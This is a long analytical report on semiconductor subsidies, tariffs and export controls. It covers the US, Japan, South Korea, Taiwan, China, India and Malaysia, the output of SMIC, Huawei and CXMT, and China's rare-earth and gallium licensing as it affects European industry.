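The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for manufacturing. The largest grants were $7.9 billion for Intel, $6.6 billion for TSMC, a little over $6 billion for the memory maker Micron, and $4.7 billion for Samsung. Companies receive the money in stages as they build. TSMC's grant was worth 10% of the $65 billion the company then planned to spend in Arizona. TSMC has since raised its commitment to $265 billion (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*), so the grant now covers 2.5%.

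A tax credit has become much more important than the grants. It began at 25% of eligible investment, and in July 2025 Congress raised it to 35% for plants and machines that enter service from 2026. The credit has no cap, and a company that owes too little tax to use it can take it as cash. Construction must begin by 31 December 2026, but a project that starts in time can claim for machines installed years later. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona factory on 4 December. It would receive $3.5 billion for each $10 billion of eligible spending there, which gave it a clear reason to start before the deadline.

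The credit is quick and predictable because officials don't have to choose between projects. For the same reason, it also pays for factories that companies would have built anyway.

In August 2025 the Trump administration took Intel shares, at $20.47 each, in exchange for $8.9 billion in grant money that the previous administration had awarded but not yet paid. The government now owns about a tenth of the company, and taxpayers will share in the gains if it recovers. Intel got the money without having to meet the remaining construction targets. It had already postponed its new plant in Ohio to 2030 or later, and the share deal did not bring that date forward. The deal also made the US government part-owner of a competitor to TSMC and Samsung, whose factories it also subsidises.

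### Tariffs and the agreement with Taiwan

Unlike a construction subsidy, a tariff can bring orders to a factory. A 25% tariff raises the price of a $100 imported chip to $125, so an American plant can charge somewhat more than $100 and still win the business. But buyers pay these higher prices, and the biggest buyers are the American companies building AI data centres.

The tariff that took effect in January 2026 adds 25% to the price of a narrow group of advanced logic chips but exempts those going into American data centres. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, calculates that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country almost entirely free of the tariff in the first half of 2026. The government was due to review the exemption by 1 July but had published nothing by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does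 and does not currently touch*). In September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a broad chip tariff that would exempt companies committed to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

Taiwan has already negotiated an exemption from American chip tariffs for companies that build factories in the United States. Under a January 2026 agreement, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government is to guarantee another $250 billion of credit. In return, the United States cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%. A Taiwanese company building an American chip factory may import 2.5 times the planned capacity free of chip tariffs during construction, and 1.5 times the new capacity after completion. For a factory with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, the limit is 50,000 a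 month during construction and 30,000 afterward. The allowance is based on capacity, so it is the same whether the factory is full or half empty.

South Korean companies are under similar pressure. The administration is threatening Samsung and SK Hynix with higher tariffs unless they expand production in the United States, according to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026). A separate American proposal would put tariffs of up to 25% on Korean goods, but it excludes chips because they fall under a different tariff law, according to the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times (안, 2026).

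Export controls can work against American efforts to attract chip factories. Lee reports that SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm dropped plans to invest about $45 billion in two memory plants in New York after struggling to get American permission to send equipment to its existing factory in Dalian, China. The planned investment was almost seven times the size of TSMC's grant, and the United States may have lost it because of its caution over the Dalian factory.

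### What TSMC makes in Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona factory makes 4 nm chips and contributes to the company's profits, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. Apple is the factory's first and largest customer. At the volume reported in AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026), the factory would need around 15,000 wafers a month, assuming each chip measures about 1 cm² and nine in ten work. That is a substantial output, though TSMC is aiming for eleven times as many wafers at 3 nm alone.

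The second factory was to start receiving machines in the last quarter of 2026, and the third in September 2027. The fifth has no public production date (GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026)). The site could eventually have from six to more than ten factories, plus packaging plants and a research centre (EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026)). In 2025 TSMC expected Arizona to hold about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and below once everything was built. Until the packaging plants open, AI processors made in Arizona depend on Asia for packaging. The first Blackwell wafers made there were sent to Taiwan.

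TSMC expects to employ more than 18,000 permanent staff at its Arizona site, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). That is almost $15 million of investment per permanent job. Construction and suppliers add tens of thousands of other jobs, but the site is still far too expensive to justify as a jobs programme, so the chips it makes have to justify the investment.

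Grants explain little of the growth in TSMC's investment from $65 billion to $265 billion, because the company added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026 without receiving a larger grant. The tax credit, the threat of tariffs and customers willing to buy every wafer all encouraged the expansion at the same time, and nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed. The customers were probably essential, since Samsung had a grant and faced the same threats but still slowed down in Texas until it had an order.

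### Japan's two approaches

Japan subsidized TSMC, an experienced manufacturer, to build in Kumamoto, on the island of Kyushu, for customers TSMC already had. The government offered up to ¥476 billion for the first plant, roughly two-fifths of the cost, and Sony and the car-parts maker Denso bought minority stakes. The plant has made 28 to 12 nm chips for cameras and cars since December 2024, but demand for such chips was weak when it opened, and it lost money in 2025. Japan has promised up to ¥732 billion more for a second plant. TSMC first planned to make chips of around 6 nm there, but told the Japanese government in February 2026 that it wanted to make 3 nm chips, for which demand is much stronger.

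Rapidus lacks TSMC's experience and customers, so the Japanese government carries most of the risk. By June 2026 the government had given the company ¥2.6 trillion (about $16 billion), according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). About ¥2.35 trillion of that was for research and development (吳 (2026), in *日本Rapidus獲政府2.3兆日圓力挺 挑戰2奈米晶片盼重振半導體榮光*), and the government spent the other ¥250 billion on shares. Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026) reports that Rapidus has raised ¥425 billion in share capital in total. Private investors have therefore put in about ¥175 billion, roughly 6% of the company's total funding.

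Japan's industry ministry plans to buy another ¥400 billion of Rapidus shares by fiscal 2029. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026) explains that more share capital should make banks more willing to lend. This is a sensible use of public money, since shareholders lose their money before lenders do. But banks will also want evidence that Rapidus will have customers for its wafers, which the government cannot provide by buying shares.

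### South Korea, Taiwan, China and India

South Korea mostly uses tax credits. In early 2025 it raised the credit for large companies' chip factories from 15% to 20%. A special law passed in January 2026 lets the state pay for power lines, water supply and other infrastructure, and creates a dedicated fund for the industry until 2036. Legislators left out the exemption from the 52-hour working week that chipmakers had wanted for their engineers. Samsung and SK Hynix led the world in memory long before these measures, and they would be expanding without them because memory is so scarce.

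Taiwan lets large companies that do a lot of research deduct from their tax 25% of their research spending and 5% of what they spend on machines for advanced processes. The rules run from 2023 to 2029 and limit the total deduction to half of a company's tax bill. The deductions help TSMC but are hardly decisive in where it builds, because its suppliers, engineers and newest processes are already in Taiwan.

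China relies more on state shareholdings. Its national fund, often called the Big Fund, raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, a total of nearly $100 billion. Provinces and cities have added a great deal more. The money helped SMIC and the memory maker YMTC to grow, but it also paid for failures such as HSMC, a foundry project in Wuhan that collapsed without producing a chip. In 2022, investigators detained several of the Big Fund's managers on suspicion of corruption.

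India offers the largest subsidies in proportion to cost. Its $10 billion programme, launched in 2021, pays half the cost of an approved project, and states add their own money. The national and state governments are together covering about 70% of Micron's $2.75 billion plant in Gujarat, which packages and tests memory chips. The Indian company Tata is building the country's first large commercial wafer factory, for chips of 28 nm and above, with technology from Powerchip of Taiwan.

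| Programme | Public money | What it pays for | Results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: CHIPS Act grants | $39 billion | Factories of Intel, TSMC, Micron, Samsung and others | TSMC and Intel make leading-edge chips in Arizona; Intel's Ohio plant is late |
| US: tax credit | 35% of eligible investment, no cap | Factories started by the end of 2026 | TSMC's fifth Arizona plant started in time |
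| US: Intel shares | $8.9 billion | About 10% of the company | No additional factory |
| Japan: TSMC in Kumamoto | Up to ¥1.2 trillion (about $7.6 billion) | Two plants | One in production; one under construction |
| Japan: Rapidus | ¥2.6 trillion (about $16 billion) | 2 nm research and a plant in Hokkaido | Test chips; volume production planned for fiscal 2027 |
| South Korea | 20% of large companies' investment | Factories and machines | Expansion in memory, probably likely without the credit |
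| Taiwan | 25% of research spending; 5% of machine spending | Research and advanced processes | TSMC keeps most new capacity at home; effect of the credit unclear |
| China: three national funds | 687 billion yuan (nearly $100 billion) | Shares in chipmakers and toolmakers | 7 nm-class chips; 8.5% of world foundry revenue |
| India | $10 billion | Half of project costs | Packaging plants open; no large-scale wafer production yet |

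### What research says about the effects

Economists usually defend chip subsidies by pointing to the learning that comes with making more wafers. If rivals abroad learn from the same wafers, part of the benefit leaves the country that paid for it. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, a working paper first issued in 2024, estimate how much. They used 17,089 survey responses in which fabless companies reported what they paid for wafers between 2004 and 2019. The survey covers about a fifth of all wafers that such companies bought. In their model, a supplier's cost falls as its experience H grows:

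cost is proportional to H^(−0.36)

H = 1 + own output at this node + 0.18 × own output at other nodes + 0.14 × other countries' output at this node

Output here means cumulative output. Each doubling of H lowers cost by 1 − 2^(−0.36), or about 22%. A foundry learns roughly seven times as much from one of its own wafers as from a foreign one, but foreign wafers may add more in total because there can be many more of them. If a newcomer has made 100,000 wafers at a node where the rest of the world has made five million, the foreign wafers add about 700,000 to its H, seven times as much as its own.

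Without any learning between countries or between nodes, the estimate drops from 22% to 4.5%. The evidence for learning across borders is that latecomers, such as China at 90 nm, started with lower prices than Taiwan and Japan had. Temporary subsidies for a new production line would produce much the same price pattern, and Goldberg and colleagues say they cannot rule them out, so the true effect of learning from abroad may be smaller.

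It has probably also shrunk since 2019, at least for China. Knowledge spreads through shared customers, machine suppliers and engineers who change jobs, and the controls of 2022 and later restrict all of these. Leading-edge producers also have few others to learn from. Rapidus can benefit from what ASML learned at TSMC, but most of what TSMC knows about 2 nm stays inside TSMC.

A subsidy race also need not be pure waste, because spillovers from each country's spending could lower costs for the others. Goldberg and colleagues have not yet published their simulations of such a race. *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policies in the Global Economy* (2024), which uses a general trade model, suggests some caution. It replaces China's ideal subsidies with random ones, between a tenth and nearly twice the ideal level, and finds that China gains little and in many cases loses. The ideal level can be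 calculated in a model, but real governments know far less about it.

The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, tracked the grants, tax concessions and cheap loans that 525 large industrial companies received from 2005 to 2024. It found that this support averaged just over 2% of chipmakers' revenue worldwide, but reached nearly 10% for those based in China in 2021 and 2022. These figures leave out state shareholdings, so they exclude the Big Fund's investments and would also exclude the US government's stake in Intel.

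Goldberg and colleagues conclude that China is not an outlier relative to the size of its economy. By their count, South Korea committed $51 to chip policies for every $1,000 of annual GDP between 2010 and 2022, and China $42. This comparison is shaky. A single programme, the Korean New Deal, accounts for $72 billion of South Korea's total of about $77 billion. The Chinese figure implies about $500 billion, mostly provincial spending estimated by a market research company whose method the researchers do not know. The OECD's figures are more useful for judging whether companies compete on equal terms, because they compare support with each company's sales.

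The OECD also attributes about 22% of growing companies' gains in world market share to subsidies. For Chinese companies, the figure is almost 60%. Those percentages cover all fifteen industries in its database, so the share for chips could be quite different. Researchers at CF40, a Chinese think tank, object that the database includes only 147 Chinese companies (Pekingnology's *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China's Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*). A better objection is that a database of large companies leaves out those that took public money and failed. Including failures such as HSMC would make China's subsidies look larger and less effective.

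### Why governments started paying

Bown and Wang (2024) attribute the recent concern about chips to China's rise and the concentration of production in a risky part of East Asia. But of the 58 policies that Goldberg and colleagues collected from 2010 to 2022, 38 mention growth and development, 23 competitiveness, 10 resilience and only 6 national security. Governments have good reason to present subsidies as plans for growth, so the dates of the policies are better evidence of their motives.

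Most of these programmes predate the export controls of October 2022, so the controls cannot have prompted them. Members of Congress introduced the first version of the CHIPS Act in June 2020, and it became law two months before the controls. Rivalry with China motivated the bill, and the chip shortage that stopped car factories in 2021 helped it pass. The shortage also led Japan to agree with TSMC that year on a factory in Kumamoto, and it partly explains India's programme, though India had been trying to attract chipmakers since at least 2012. Rapidus, which also predates the controls, was more a response to Japan's fall from half of world chip sales in 1988 to a tenth in 2019, and to unease about relying on Taiwan. South Korea and Taiwan were largely responding to other countries' subsidies, including the American ones.

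China set up its first chip fund eight years before the 2022 controls. The second followed American action against the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei in 2018 and 2019. The third, larger than the first two combined, came nineteen months after the October 2022 rules. By then, Chinese chipmakers could get many of the machines they needed only by helping someone in China build them.

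## How Taiwan, South Korea, Southeast Asia and China adapt to the controls

The American controls on chipmaking machines cover foreign-owned factories in China as well as Chinese ones, and South Korean companies own some of the most important. Samsung makes NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes NAND in Dalian, in a plant it agreed to buy from Intel in 2020, and DRAM, the working memory of computers, in Wuxi. By outside estimates, Xi'an produces roughly 40% of Samsung's NAND, and Wuxi a similar share of SK Hynix's DRAM. The October 2022 rule required licences for tools going to plants that made NAND with 128 or more layers of memory cells, or DRAM at 18 nm or below, which included all three plants.

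### Yearly licences for South Korean plants

Washington did not want to shut these plants, because much of the world's memory came from them. It gave both companies a one-year waiver within days and extended the permission indefinitely in 2023. Export Compliance Daily (2025) notes that BIS had worked with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting supply chains. The 2023 permission made the plants "validated end users", to which suppliers can ship approved kinds of goods without applying for a licence each time.

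The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) withdrew validated end-user status from all three plants at the end of 2025. The bureau expected this to result in about 1,000 extra licence applications a year. The Commerce Department called the old arrangement a "Biden-era loophole", according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026).

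Annual licences have replaced the earlier arrangement. They let suppliers send certain equipment in limited quantities, but nothing for expanding capacity or upgrading technology (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*). SK Hynix received approval for 2026 but was still negotiating for 2027 in early November.

A ban on upgrades hurts a memory plant more than a car-chip plant, because NAND makers compete mainly on cost per bit. Suppose a newer process fits 50% more bits on a wafer and costs 10% more to run. The cost per bit falls to 1.1 / 1.5, or 73% of the old level, so a plant stuck on the old process pays 36% more per bit than an upgraded rival. Buyers overlooked such differences while memory was scarce. But NAND prices fell across all product lines in November, and TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027, according to Reuters'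 *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026).

Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to modernise their Chinese plants while they can. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that both were raising equipment spending at their NAND plants there through 2027 and upgrading existing lines. Their licences exclude upgrades, so they are presumably using machines they already had or buying some that American law does not cover. SK Hynix has worked around such limits before. The US government objected in 2021 to an EUV machine in Wuxi, and South Korean newspapers reported in early 2024 that the company planned to fly wafers to South Korea for the EUV steps and back to Wuxi for the rest.

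SK Hynix also wants to fill an empty cleanroom (a dust-free hall for chipmaking machines) in Dalian. It argues that this is not expansion, because the building already exists. The argument is weak, since new machines would raise output. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, has told the company that he does not want American tools used for that, but he has not formally refused. Executives from SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm met Commerce officials nearly ten times between late August and early November. The Treasury would also have to agree, because it restricts some investments in China.

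SK Hynix had said Dalian's profits could help pay for the New York plants that Solidigm gave up in December. One of Reuters' sources also blames the slowdown in the NAND market, so the licence dispute may not have been decisive by itself. Samsung is separately worried about its foundry, because the November 2026 rule removes a quick way to clear orders from small designers in third countries, as 이 reports.

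### Memory for AI processors

In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the control list and used the foreign direct product rule to cover stacks made in South Korea. The rule measures a stack by its bandwidth density:

bandwidth density = gigabytes per second / area of the stack in square millimetres

An HBM stack is on the control list if its bandwidth divided by its area is above 2 GB/s per mm². An HBM3 stack moves 819 GB/s and covers about 120 mm², which gives it a density of almost 7. Every kind of HBM on sale at the time was over the limit. Stacks already joined to a processor count as part of that processor, so Nvidia could ship HBM to China in its H20 whenever officials allowed the chip's sale.

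Samsung had more to lose from the controls than SK Hynix, which sold most of its HBM to Nvidia. According to press reports, China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. By 2026 the loss of Chinese sales hardly mattered, because Samsung could sell that production capacity to customers elsewhere.

Chinese buyers stockpiled high-bandwidth memory before the United States banned its export to China. The research company SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks of it, mainly from Samsung. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors needs eight stacks, so that would be enough for about 1.6 million processors.

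### Taiwan keeps its newest process at home

Taiwan loses little directly from the American controls, since TSMC has more orders than it can fill. TSMC's Nanjing plant, which makes only 28 and 16 nm chips, needs annual licences too, because the VEU authorizations withdrawn in 2025 included those of Taiwanese-owned plants, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. Taiwan's government worries more that American tariffs will cause its most valuable industry to move to the United States.

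Taiwanese companies need their government's approval for large investments abroad, and for years officials used this requirement to keep TSMC's overseas plants at least one generation behind its plants in Taiwan. In April 2025 legislators gave officials explicit power to block an investment on national security grounds. Later that year Lin Fa-tsung, a deputy science minister, described a stricter rule, under which the technology used abroad must be two generations behind that used in Taiwan.

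TSMC's second Arizona factory is to make 3 nm chips, and whether that complies depends on how officials count generations. TSMC planned to follow its 2 nm process with A16, which has similar transistors but supplies power from the back of the chip. The Arizona plan complies only if officials count A16 as a new generation rather than a version of 2 nm, because 3 nm would then be two generations behind.

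TSMC would probably keep its newest process in Taiwan even without the 2025 law, because the engineers who develop it need to be near the first factory that runs it. The law's highest fine is NT$10 million, or about $300,000, and TSMC makes that much operating profit in under two minutes. The government can persuade TSMC more effectively through its stake of about 6% in the company and its decisions on land, water and electricity. The law also helps Taiwanese officials negotiate with Washington, because they can say it limits what they can offer.

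In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei, SMIC and many of their subsidiaries to its own list of restricted buyers. Taiwanese companies now need a permit to send them strategic goods. TSMC had stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020, so the listing mattered more for smaller suppliers of materials, equipment parts and factory systems, whose products often contain too little American technology for American law to cover.

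Many Taiwanese see the concentration of chipmaking on the island as protection, which they call the silicon shield. On this view, China would hesitate to attack because a war would cut off its own supply of chips, and the United States would have to help because its economy depends on TSMC. Opposition politicians say that every factory in Arizona gives Americans less reason to help. In 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick proposed that American factories make half of the chips America needs. Taiwan rejected the idea, and in February 2026 its vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said it would be impossible to move 40% of the island's chip capacity.

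For the next several years, TSMC's Arizona site looks like a small danger to Taiwan's "silicon shield". If the site reaches the planned 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below, nearly all of the other 70% will still be in Taiwan, and losing it would be a disaster for Apple and Nvidia. The argument that China is deterred by its own need for Taiwanese chips is shakier. American controls have already cut Chinese companies off from TSMC's AI processors, and since November they have made it harder to order advanced phone chips from TSMC. China would therefore lose less in a war than it would have in 2019, and the controls have probably weakened this deterrent more than TSMC's factories abroad have. The shield may also never have worked, because China's leaders treat Taiwan as a question of sovereignty and might accept very large economic losses over it.

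### Malaysia and Singapore between two customers

Companies that sell to both American and Chinese customers want factories in places that neither country's government objects to. In 2024 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, offered his country as "the most neutral and non-aligned location" for making chips. Malaysia already packaged and tested about 13% of the world's chips, many of them around Penang, where Intel opened a plant in 1972. Intel and Infineon have expanded in the country since the trade conflict began. China's TongFu runs a former AMD packaging plant in Penang, which lets it serve American customers from outside China.

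Singapore offers older-node manufacturing to customers who want a supplier outside China and Taiwan. NXP and the Taiwanese foundry Vanguard are building a $7.8 billion factory there for chips of 130 to 40 nm. Singapore has little land or spare electricity for data centres, so many have gone to Johor, just across the border in Malaysia.

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026, data centres and cloud computing brought in RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion), more than a third of all approved investment in the country (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). Some of the demand came from Chinese companies renting chips they could not import. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York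 Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba. On 24 November the United States put Speedmatrix on the Entity List, along with the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and five related firms. Megaspeed denies that it helped anyone evade the controls.

Malaysia has tried to satisfy Washington without turning Chinese investors away. Since July 2025, anyone exporting American AI chips from Malaysia has had to notify the government 30 days ahead. After the November listings, officials told data centres not to host or serve the seven companies. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said operators should follow the American rules, but also that he had received no evidence of illegal re-exports by data-centre tenants.

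The new licence requirements threaten the part of the data-centre business that depends on Chinese customers. A data centre's suppliers need a licence once it provides these customers with more computing power than about 760 H100s, which draw roughly one megawatt with servers and cooling. Malaysia's 117 approved data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, an average of about 200 megawatts each, so a site planned around a large Chinese tenant would pass the threshold almost immediately.

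Bankers were already nervous before BIS released the rule. Three days earlier, on 13 November, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled. A former project manager told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia may never materialise. He said operators had reserved a lot of electricity early to fix its price, despite risking a penalty if they didn't use it. Some of that capacity was speculative from the start, so Malaysia would lose less from its cancellation than the raw figure implies.

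American cloud companies will suffer least, since they can import the chips without a licence if their suppliers report the sales. The United States was the largest foreign investor in Malaysia over those nine months, with about RM60 billion across all industries, compared with around RM38 billion from China. Malaysia may therefore keep much of its data-centre industry, but with more American operators and fewer local ones. It can still package ordinary chips for both sides, but has had to accept American terms for AI processors.

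### What SMIC, Huawei and CXMT produce

SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and its revenue passed $3 billion for the first time (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). In the third quarter, revenue reached $3.19 billion and China accounted for 90.8% of sales (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*), up from about 74% in 2022.

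James says the sanctions gave SMIC a captive AI market, but the AI-related products that Ma lists are simpler ones, such as power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. Consumer electronics made up 44% of SMIC's revenue in the second quarter, according to Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026). China made 484 billion integrated circuits in 2025, more than four times as many as in 2015, according to Wang's *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* (2026). Most of these are mature-node chips, so the total is a poor measure of advanced chip production.

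SMIC's best process, N+3, is a denser version of its 7 nm technology. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with N+3. The transistors are closer together than before, but the chip is still much less energy-efficient than its foreign competitors.

Huawei's chip yields are uncertain. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40% of its AI dies worked, double the share a year earlier. The 910B die measures about 6.65 cm², so the yield formula gives 0.14 defects per square centimetre. That would be close to the rate of a well-running process, which is implausible for a factory that exposes its finest layers several times. The 40% probably includes dies with faulty blocks switched off.

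Estimates of Huawei's output also differ widely. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 AI processors that year. A few months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of the 910C alone in 2026. Some of the earlier processors contained TSMC dies obtained through Sophgo, so they are poor evidence of what SMIC can do. The performance gap is clearer, since Huawei's Ascend 950, announced for 2026, performs one quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, about half that of an H200.

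Fifteen Chinese designers of AI chips are competing for SMIC's limited 7 nm-class capacity, according to Liang and Li's *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (2026). For Huawei, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may become the tighter limit. Its 910C processor uses two 910B dies. A wafer holds about 80 of these dies, and at a 40% yield 32 of them work, enough for 16 processors. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, could produce about two million HBM stacks in 2026. At eight stacks per processor, that is enough for 250,000 processors, which would require only about 1,300 SMIC wafers a month. CSIS wrote in March 2025 that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. If these estimates are even roughly right, Huawei will run short of HBM well before wafers once its foreign stockpile is gone.

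CXMT is much stronger in ordinary memory. It had about 4% of the world DRAM market in mid-2025, according to its share prospectus. In August 2026 the Taiwanese trade publication Digitimes reported that CXMT's DDR5, the current standard for PCs and servers, came within 1% of SK Hynix's in a benchmark. HBM is harder to make because the manufacturer has to thin the dies, stack them and connect them with thousands of vertical wires, and one bad die can ruin the whole stack.

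### Chinese machines in Chinese factories

Press reports in late 2025 said that chipmakers applying to add capacity had to show that at least half of their machines would be Chinese. The government has not published such a rule, and officials reportedly make exceptions where no Chinese machine exists. According to other reports in the Chinese press, domestic machines made up 35% of the total in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier.

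Those shares look too high if they are measured in money. The table compares sales by Naura and AMEC, two of China's largest toolmakers, with China's total equipment purchases as counted by the industry association SEMI.

| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China's purchases of chipmaking equipment | $29.6 billion | $49.6 billion |
| Combined sales of Naura and AMEC | about $2.0 billion | about $5.4 billion |
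| Their sales as a share of purchases | 7% | 11% |

Smaller Chinese toolmakers add a few percentage points, but Naura's figure includes some products for other industries. Domestic suppliers therefore probably had about 15% of the market by value in 2024. The higher press figures may be based on the number of machines sold, which would give a cheap cleaning tool the same weight as a lithography machine.

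Chinese equipment makers do best in cleaning, etching and deposition. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, sees the remaining gaps in lithography, high-end measurement and the leading edge. A factory can therefore replace half of its machines with Chinese ones and still depend on ASML's lithography machines for every wafer.

### Slower progress or faster substitution

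The best evidence that controls slowed China is that SMIC has not moved to a new generation of chips. TSMC began volume production at 7 nm in 2018, and SMIC shipped its first 7 nm-class chips three years later. At the end of 2026, TSMC is selling 2 nm chips while SMIC is still improving its 7 nm technology, so the gap has grown to about eight years. This slightly overstates the gap, since SMIC's N+3 process is denser than TSMC's 2018 process. SMIC has also been unable to get an EUV machine since 2019, so the main cause of the gap predates the American rules of 2022.

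Chinese AI developers have also felt the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's processors, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. The reported failure is unusually good evidence that Huawei's chips were not an adequate substitute, because DeepSeek had strong political reasons to make them work.

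People who think the controls backfired can point to the Chinese toolmakers Naura and AMEC, which almost tripled their sales in three years while the market grew by about two-thirds. Before 2022, a Chinese factory manager who chose an untested domestic machine risked ruining wafers for no benefit. After that, an American machine might not arrive, or might lose its service engineer. The controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers, and the toolmakers improved by fixing the problems those customers found. Ma, writing in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes industry observers who call the switch to domestic machines irreversible, whatever Washington does next. They are probably right about etching and cleaning machines.

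The controls helped Chinese suppliers that already had a usable product to sell it. They also set China back by years in EUV lithography and HBM, where its suppliers had little to offer. So far, this delay has mattered more for the American aim of limiting AI computing.

Sales of Chinese AI processors are a less reliable guide, because Beijing also influences what companies buy. BIS approved exports of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, but its records mark them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If all of them were H200s, they would have more than four times the computing power of the 250,000 processors that CXMT could supply with memory. Chinese officials have repeatedly discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, including models that Washington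 allowed. Some of Huawei's customers may therefore be buying its chips because of Beijing's restrictions and would not return to Nvidia if Washington lifted its own.

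## How China's own export controls reach European industry

China has little advanced chip technology to withhold, but it refines nearly all of the world's gallium and most of its rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and coatings. Its factories also package a large share of the world's simple chips. Since 2023 the government has required licences for more and more of these exports, and in 2025 licensing delays stopped production lines in Europe.

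### How a Chinese licence works

Under the Export Control Law of 2020, the government keeps a list of goods with both civilian and military uses. A Chinese company that wants to export a listed item must apply to the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and name the foreign buyer, the end user and the purpose. The end user usually has to promise in writing not to resell the goods or use them for anything else. Officials have 45 working days to decide, and customs will not release the shipment without a licence. An ordinary licence covers one end user and lasts up to a year.

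Many carmakers keep only a few weeks' supply of parts, so slow licensing can stop a factory even if officials never refuse an application. The Chinese government also learns in detail from the applications which foreign companies depend on which materials.

### From gallium to rare earths

China announced its first licence requirement for chip materials on 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its restrictions on immersion DUV machines. The requirement covered gallium, which is used in some power and radio chips, and germanium, which is used in optical fibre and infrared lenses. From 1 August exporters needed a licence for every destination, and Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal that month. Shipments resumed in the autumn.

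In December 2024, a day after the American rule on HBM and chipmaking tools, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The ban also affected Europeans because it prohibited companies in any country from passing Chinese material on to American buyers. A German trader, for example, could no longer resell Chinese germanium in Texas. American buyers also began competing with Europeans for the small supply from other countries. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that germanium cost nearly $5,000 a kilogram, up from just over $1,000 at the start of 2023.

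China introduced its rare-earth controls of April 2025 two days after new American tariffs, but applied them to exports to all countries. They covered seven metals and the magnets that contain them, which carmakers need for electric motors. China exported about 1,200 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in May, some 74% less than a year earlier. In early June the European car suppliers' association CLEPA said that several production lines had stopped, and that Chinese officials had approved only about a quarter of the hundreds of export licence applications made since April. Yttrium, one of the seven metals, protects the inside of chip-etching machines. In November 2025 Reuters reported that yttrium oxide cost about $270 a kilogram in Europe and $7 in China. Since China had plenty of yttrium, a gap that wide suggests that the high European price came from a shortage of export licences.

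In October 2025, ten days after the American Affiliates Rule, China announced a much broader set of controls that used American methods. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods, such as magnets, if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. The American limit for most destinations is 25%. Rare earths for making chips at 14 nm and below would have faced case-by-case review, which would have affected TSMC and probably ASML. The rules on foreign-made goods were due to start in December 2025 but never took effect.

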